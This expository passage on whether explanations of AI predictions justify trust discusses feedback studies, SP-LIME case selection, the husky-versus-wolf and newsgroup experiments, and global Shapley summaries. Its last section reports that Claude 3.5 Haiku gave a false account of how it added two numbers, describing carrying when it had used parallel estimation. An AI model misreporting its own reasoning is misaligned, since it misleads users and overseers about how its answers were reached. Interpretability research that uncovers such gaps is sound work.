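| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

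When people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. The idea is reasonable, and the direction of the result stayed the same when they adjusted for other differences between the studies one at a time. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so those that included it may have differed in other ways that helped.

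The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people received feedback after every case, and those who saw explanations did better than either people or the model alone. Explanations with feedback succeeded by this measure, but people who saw only the model's confidence did just as well. Explanations may need feedback to be useful, but feedback wasn't enough to make these ones useful.

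The quiz players had more opportunity to learn than people in most experiments, because they worked with AI systems over many rounds. Their errors on the bonus questions fell from 28% to 18%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the format or changes in the questions.

Medical feedback is often slower and less reliable than feedback in a quiz. A patient diagnosed with flu and sent home may never return, and an unnecessary operation can appear successful. Berger and colleagues point out that delayed or inaccurate feedback makes learning harder.

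Accurate models also give their users few errors to learn from. Suppose the doctor learns the true diagnosis of 100 patients. If the model is right 80% of the time, she sees 20 errors. That is probably enough to tell whether most of the errors had plausible explanations (about 16) or only a minority did (about 6), and so whether a plausible explanation is a useful sign that a prediction is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, she sees only five errors, and four plausible explanations out of five could easily be chance. She would need about 400 patients with known outcomes to see 20 errors. A hospital that pools cases from all its doctors could reach that number much sooner, if someone records how plausible each explanation seemed before the outcome was known.

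## Whether explained cases justify trust in the whole model

Explaining several predictions can reveal more about a model than explaining one. Of the two flu models described earlier, the first predicts flu only if the patient has both a sneeze and a headache, and the second predicts it if she has either. For a patient with both symptoms, the two models have the same Shapley values. For a patient who only sneezes, the sneeze has a Shapley value of 0 in the first model and 0.6 in the second. A doctor who read both patients' explanations could tell the models apart.

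A hospital deciding whether to install a model might therefore ask someone to read explanations for a range of patients. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as a supplement to held-out accuracy. Reading thousands of explanations would take too long, so they also devised SP-LIME, which chooses a few.

### How SP-LIME chooses cases

SP-LIME looks for a small set of explanations that together contain as many important features as possible. ("SP" stands for "submodular pick". "Submodular" means that each explanation adds less when the set already contains more.) The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations she is willing to read, and the program does the rest:

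1. It runs LIME on all $n$ cases in a dataset.
2. It puts the results in a matrix $W$ with a row for each case and a column for each feature. $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring its sign. It is 0 if the feature doesn't appear there.
3. It calculates an importance $I_j$ for each feature by adding up the feature's column and taking the square root.
4. It picks the explanation whose features have the highest total importance. It then keeps adding whichever explanation contributes the most importance from features the user hasn't seen yet, until it has $B$ of them.

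In symbols, the importance of a feature and the coverage of a set $V$ of explanations are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]\, I_j.$$

Suppose there are four patients and five features, every weight is 0 or 1, and the doctor will read two explanations.

| Patient | a | b | c | d | e | Added by first pick | Added by second pick |
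|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *Importance* | *1* | *1.73* | *1* | *1* | *1* | | |

Patients 1 and 2 tie for the first pick, so the program takes patient 1, who comes first in the list. Patient 2's explanation would now add only feature c, while patient 4's would add d and e, so the program takes patient 4 next. The doctor sees four of the five features but not c. If c is the patient's ID number, she misses the one feature that should worry her.

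Finding the best possible set is impractical for large datasets, since there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 cases out of 1,000. Picking one explanation at a time is quick and has a guarantee. Let $C^*$ be the coverage of the best set of $B$ explanations, and $C$ the coverage of those picked so far. Adding the whole best set would raise the coverage by at least $C^* - C$, so at least one of its $B$ members must add $(C^* - C)/B$ or more. The program's next pick adds at least as much as that member would. Each pick therefore closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap, and after $B$ picks

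$$c(V) \;\geq\; \Bigl[1 - \bigl(1 - \tfrac{1}{B}\bigr)^{B}\Bigr]\, C^* \;\geq\; \Bigl(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\Bigr)\, C^* \;\approx\; 0.63\, C^*.$$

With a budget of two explanations, the coverage is at least 75% of the best possible. In the example, it is the best possible, but c is still missing. The guarantee only compares the chosen explanations with other sets of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour any such set can reveal.

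SP-LIME is also likely to leave out rare features. If all weights are 1, a feature that appears in 400 explanations has an importance of 20, and a feature that appears in one has an importance of 1. The square root narrows the gap, which would otherwise be 400 to 1, but a flaw that affects few patients will still be shown late. SP-LIME also counts a feature as covered once the user has seen it in a single explanation. In the sickness-score example, a fever raised the score for a patient without a cough and lowered it for a patient with one. After the doctor has seen one of these cases, the other adds no coverage for fever, so SP-LIME may leave it out.

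### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to their book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 20% of one class and 10% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at a few explanations for each forest, marked as untrustworthy any artificial features that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Across 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than the alternatives. Its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen cases was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

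The experiment with people used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not be useful on other data.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which got about 190 more of the 1,638 web pages wrong than the other one. The participants were online workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They compared the two classifiers on six documents, with up to six highlighted words in each explanation, and said which would do better in the real world. The four groups of 100 differed in the explanation method and in how the researchers chose the documents. All four groups were good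 at identifying the better classifier, and the group with SP-LIME did best.

This is good evidence that a handful of explained cases can correct a misleading test score. But no group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the explanations contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues partly address this by citing an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the problem. The participants also only had to decide which classifier was better, and the better one was still wrong about 31% of the new pages, so choosing it correctly is no reason to trust it.

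In another experiment, online workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ten people did this in the first round, producing ten new classifiers. Five people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy improved on the test web pages, which the workers never saw, and it improved more when the explained cases were selected with SP-LIME than when they were selected at random.

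Here the explanations were useful even though nobody had to use them to decide whether the model was trustworthy. The workers used them to find faults, and the researchers used new data to confirm that the repairs had worked. This fits Ferrario and Loi's view that explanations can help improve a model but that its test results are what justify trusting it afterwards. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. With SP-LIME, they removed 200 on average, and at least half of the workers chose 174 of them. Such agreement is likely when irrelevant words are as obvious as "Host". Doctors might agree much less about which parts of a patient's record a model should ignore.

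### Huskies and wolves

In the same paper's best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. In the 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

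| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds because they had more time to think. Extra time is unlikely to account for all 13 students who newly noticed the snow, since the explanations highlighted it directly.

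The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students saw only a bad model. Trust would also have fallen if explanations made people suspicious of every model, rather than helping them recognize a bad one. A fairer test would include a sound model and check that people still trusted it. The flaw was also unusually easy to find, because snow is visible, everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf, and both of the errors shown involved it.

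### How much ten good explanations prove

Suppose a doctor reads the explanations of ten randomly chosen predictions and finds that all ten are sound, meaning that the model relied on sensible reasons. If a share $u$ of all the model's explanations is unsound, the chance of drawing ten sound ones is $(1-u)^{10}$. This is 5% when

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, her ten good cases are therefore compatible with the reasons being unsound for up to 26% of the model's predictions.

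| Random cases, all sound | Unsound share not yet ruled out |
|---|---|
| 6 | up to 39% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

At two minutes each, 100 explanations would take more than three hours, and the result would still allow 30 unsound predictions in every 1,000.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the explanations are faithful and that the doctor recognises every unsound one. If she recognises only half of them, ten apparently good cases are compatible with up to 52% being unsound. The limits also apply only to patients from the same population as the ten. They don't apply to cases chosen by SP-LIME, which selects for variety rather than at random. Its selection may be more likely to show her a strange feature, but she can't use it to estimate how common unsound reasons are.

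A single bad case can undermine trust more than ten good ones can establish it. One explanation that depends on "Posting" refutes the claim that the classifier always relies on the subject of the message. The reader can then check how often the word appears in each class of training messages. Without such a check, one bad case reveals little about how common the problem is. Even if only 0.5% of a model's explanations were unsound, about one in twenty random samples of ten explanations would include an unsound one.

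### Rules that people infer from a few cases

Readers also infer rules from explanations, such as "this model pays attention to positive words". Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested such rules in *EXSUM* by counting how often they hold.

One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 95.6% of the time. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a Shapley value of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only 3.1% of words with a more positive meaning, such as "flawless", had a value at least that high. A reader who inferred from the one sentence that such words always count for at least as much as "memorable" would be wrong about nearly all of them.

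The rule is stricter than the one most readers would have in mind, since it treats the value from one sentence as a minimum for all the others. But a looser rule isn't much use either. To be right about 90% of the time, it has to allow any value from −0.01 to 1, which means only that very positive words rarely count against a positive review. Words such as "the" and "of" had values between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time, though readers might assume they hardly matter.

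Zhou and colleagues describe a rule by three numbers. Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often it holds for them. Sharpness measures how narrow its predictions are, so a rule can't score well just by allowing almost anything. The original "memorable" rule has a sharpness of 99.8% and a validity of 3.1%, while the looser version has a sharpness of about 29% and a validity of about 90%.

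The researchers then used formulas to simulate people who read 1, 10 or 30 explanations and drew conclusions from them. One simulated reader expected each word to have about the same value in new sentences as in those it had already read.

| Explanations read | Coverage, SP-LIME's choice | Validity, SP-LIME's choice | Coverage, random choice | Validity, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 51% | 17% | 41% |
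| 10 | 49% | 66% | 41% | 68% |
| 30 | 57% | 73% | 51% | 78% |

The cases SP-LIME chose showed this reader more words than random cases did, but with 10 or 30 explanations, what the reader learned from them was less reliable. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the selection containing too few common words. SP-LIME may still be preferable for finding strange features, but random cases are better for learning what the model usually does.

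Another imaginary reader began with the belief that words like "the" don't matter and moved halfway towards whatever the explanations suggested. With randomly chosen cases, this reader's rule was valid 58% of the time after one explanation and 57% after thirty. More evidence didn't help because the formula always gave the initial belief the same weight. Real people may revise their beliefs more readily, so the result is best seen as a warning about what happens if they don't.

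Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours studying explanations of 300 sentences and wrote nine rules that covered every word. The rules held for 89.4% of words in new sentences, but they were so loose that a value picked at random would have satisfied them about 74% of the time. If researchers with special software reach only a rough understanding in three hours, a doctor is unlikely to learn much about a model's general behaviour from ten cases.

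### Flaws that nobody suspects

A word like "Posting" or snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise as a bad reason for a prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

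They created such models by adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called a model spurious if this moved more than 85% of the images to the class with the signal, and normal if it moved less than 10% for every signal.

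The results depended on what the user already knew. If she suspected the tag or the stripes and looked at the explanation of an image that contained them, feature attributions could confirm that the model relied on them. Attributions were less effective for the blurred background, which is harder to see in a heatmap. If she looked only at ordinary images, the explanations of the spurious and normal models were too similar to reveal the flaw reliably.

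Feature attributions also sometimes highlighted a signal when the model did not rely on it. A single bad explanation is therefore weaker evidence against a model than it first seems, because the explanation itself may be wrong. The engineer can find out whether the model relies on the tag by running it on the same X-rays with and without the tag. This is a better test than reading more explanations, but she has to suspect the tag first.

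Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the classifier's reliance on such signals. With the warning, only one kind helped, and only when the signals were visible. This kind measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the model's output.

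These findings are stronger evidence than the husky experiment because the study was much larger and had a control group. They don't refute it, though. The students in the husky experiment saw two revealing errors, and the feature attributions in the later study came from methods other than LIME. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how general the negative result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation reveals spurious signals that are unknown in advance, and argues that some types may be effective. Even with an effective explanation, a person would have to notice the signal and realise that it was irrelevant. This is hard in medicine, where a model for detecting hip fractures turned out to rely on the type of scanner.

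### Feeling that one understands the model

People who have read a few explanations may believe they understand the model better than they do. Psychologists have found the same overconfidence about everyday objects. People rate their understanding of a bicycle or a crossbow highly, then lower the rating once they have to explain how it works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

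Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in 40 people they observed in person and 107 who took part online. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default and Shapley values for the applicant's features. When the researchers then examined how well participants understood the model, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding.

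The task was harder than it looked. The model used seven features, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four, so there were $2^5 \times 3 \times 4 = 384$ possible kinds of applicant. Sixteen explanations cover at most about 4% of them. Participants could predict the rest only by assuming that a feature counts about the same in every application, and Shapley values don't show which combinations of features make this assumption fail.

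Faithful explanations can mislead people too. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of models simple enough to read in full. Participants judged one statement that followed from the explanation and another that went beyond it. For example, a counterfactual shows which change would alter a decision, but not how important each feature is to the model. Participants were more likely to read too much into the kinds of explanation they found easiest to understand, and those who did tended to be overconfident.

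How an explanation looks can also affect how predictable a model seems. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classified sentences as positive or negative. Some participants saw the weight of each word as a coloured heatmap and others saw the same weights as bars. The program seemed more predictable to people with heatmaps, but the format made no significant difference to how well people predicted it. When the researchers made the program behave more randomly, participants' predictions got worse, yet it did not seem less predictable to them. After adjusting for other differences, people who trusted the program more were less accurate at predicting it, and people who found it more predictable were moderately more accurate. Without the adjustment, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how predictable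 people found the program and how well they predicted it.

A hospital that wants to know whether its staff understand a model should therefore ask them to predict the model's output for new patients and count how often they are right. Asking whether the explanations were clear would only measure how clear the staff found them.

#### How much the cases affect trust

If people judge a model by the cases they see, people who see different cases should trust it to different degrees. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-lesion experiment. Each of the 418 participants assessed one of five sets of 15 predictions. For each prediction, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a heatmap. Afterwards, they completed a questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole.

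The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variance in participants' trust in single predictions and only 0.2% of the variance in their trust in the system. A group of participant characteristics, including knowledge of AI and of skin cancer, explained a further 14.5% of the variance in system-level trust. Of these, only participants' inclination to trust AI before the experiment had a significant effect.

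This suggests that people don't simply add up their experience of single cases to form a view of the whole system. But the participants never learned which predictions were right, so they had limited grounds for changing their view. Each of the five sets also contained the same kinds of success, failure and conflicting information, and sets that differed more might have had a larger effect. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people without them would have responded differently.

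Ventura and colleagues also report much higher figures for calibration error, the gap between someone's trust and the model's measured performance. On average, the set of cases explained 30.6% of the variance in this gap for single predictions and 12.4% for the system. They take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in quality between the sets. However, the figure could be high even if nobody noticed anything. If everyone reported 70% trust regardless of their set, people whose set was 60% accurate would be 10 points out, and people whose set was 90% accurate would be 20 points out. The set would then explain all of the variation in the error.

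### Summaries of every case

A computer can explain every prediction in a dataset and summarise the results, which avoids relying on a handful of cases. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed one such method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The method groups similar heatmaps, and a person then looks at examples from each group.

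In the researchers' best-known example, an image classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. A random sample of ten horse photographs would include at least one with the tag 89% of the time, so grouping heatmaps isn't essential for finding a flaw this common, but it is more useful for rare ones. If the tag appeared in only 10 of 1,000 photographs, a random sample of ten would miss it about 90% of the time, whereas the ten tagged photographs might have similar enough heatmaps to form a group. The method is only semi-automated, because someone still has to look at the group and recognise that the tag is irrelevant. It would also be less effective for a signal that leaves no clear trace in the heatmaps,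 such as a blurred background.

Shapley values are easier to summarise because they are all in the same units. In *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020), Scott Lundberg and colleagues presented a fast way to calculate them exactly for models made of decision trees, so a hospital could explain every prediction in its records. Adding up a feature's absolute Shapley values over all patients measures its overall importance. If the signs were kept, a feature that adds 0.3 to the prediction for half of the patients and subtracts 0.3 for the others would seem to have no effect.

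A feature's total effect across all patients can hide a large effect on a few of them. A blood test that changes the output by 0.5 for one patient in 100 has the same total as one that changes it by 0.005 for every patient, but only the first could decide a diagnosis. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plot each patient as a separate dot, which makes rare but large effects visible.

Researchers also used Shapley values to monitor a model after training. The model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later data. The change was obvious when they divided the model's error among its features and looked at the room's share, but it didn't show up in a graph of the overall error. A hospital can use this kind of summary to detect such a change without anyone having to form a general impression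 of the model.

Summarising heatmaps in the same way doesn't work. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that a pixel's importance applies to only one image, so averaging the same pixel over many images would mix unrelated things. SP-LIME has a similar problem with photographs because a patch in one has no counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the question of how to choose photographs for later work. Schrouff and colleagues instead score concepts, such as a colour or a shape, which can occur in any image, and average those scores.

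The way the scores are combined can affect the conclusion. An earlier concept method counts how often a concept pushes the output up, but not by how much. Schrouff and colleagues applied it to a model that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. Colour was irrelevant, and the model classified every test image correctly, but the earlier method found that colour had a significant effect in two of the model's three layers. Their own method, which accounts for the size of each effect, did not make this mistake.

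Summaries of this kind remove the uncertainty that comes from reading only ten cases, but they describe the model's behaviour only on collected data. For the newsgroup data, a summary would have put "Posting" near the top, where a reader could have spotted it. The summary could not have shown how the classifier would treat words that appear only in new web pages.

### Tracing a language model one prompt at a time

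Researchers at Anthropic have developed a more detailed kind of local explanation for language models, the *attribution graph*. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces parts of the model with a substitute made of units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, then graphs how these units influenced each other and the answer for one prompt.

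One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph included units for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". To test whether the model used this intermediate step, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas units with that of units for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", as predicted. Because changing the step inside the model changed the answer, the experiment is strong evidence that the model used the step on this prompt.

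Attribution graphs can also show that a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of units estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. A user who believed this would have been wrong about how the model got the answer, although the answer was correct.

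The researchers caution that a graph describes the model's behaviour on only one prompt. Their examples show that a mechanism exists in some contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others. The substitute model may also reach the same output in a different way from the original. The researchers tried to find connections between units that hold across all prompts, but many of the strong ones link units that are rarely active together, so they have little effect in practice.

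They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This makes it hard to infer anything about the whole model from the successful cases, even if there are many. Suppose someone traces 100 random prompts, gets 25 readable graphs and finds sound reasoning in all of them. The calculation for random samples doesn't apply to those 25, because prompts with readable graphs may be the ones on which the model does something simple. The model could have reached its answers to the other 75 in ways nobody would accept.
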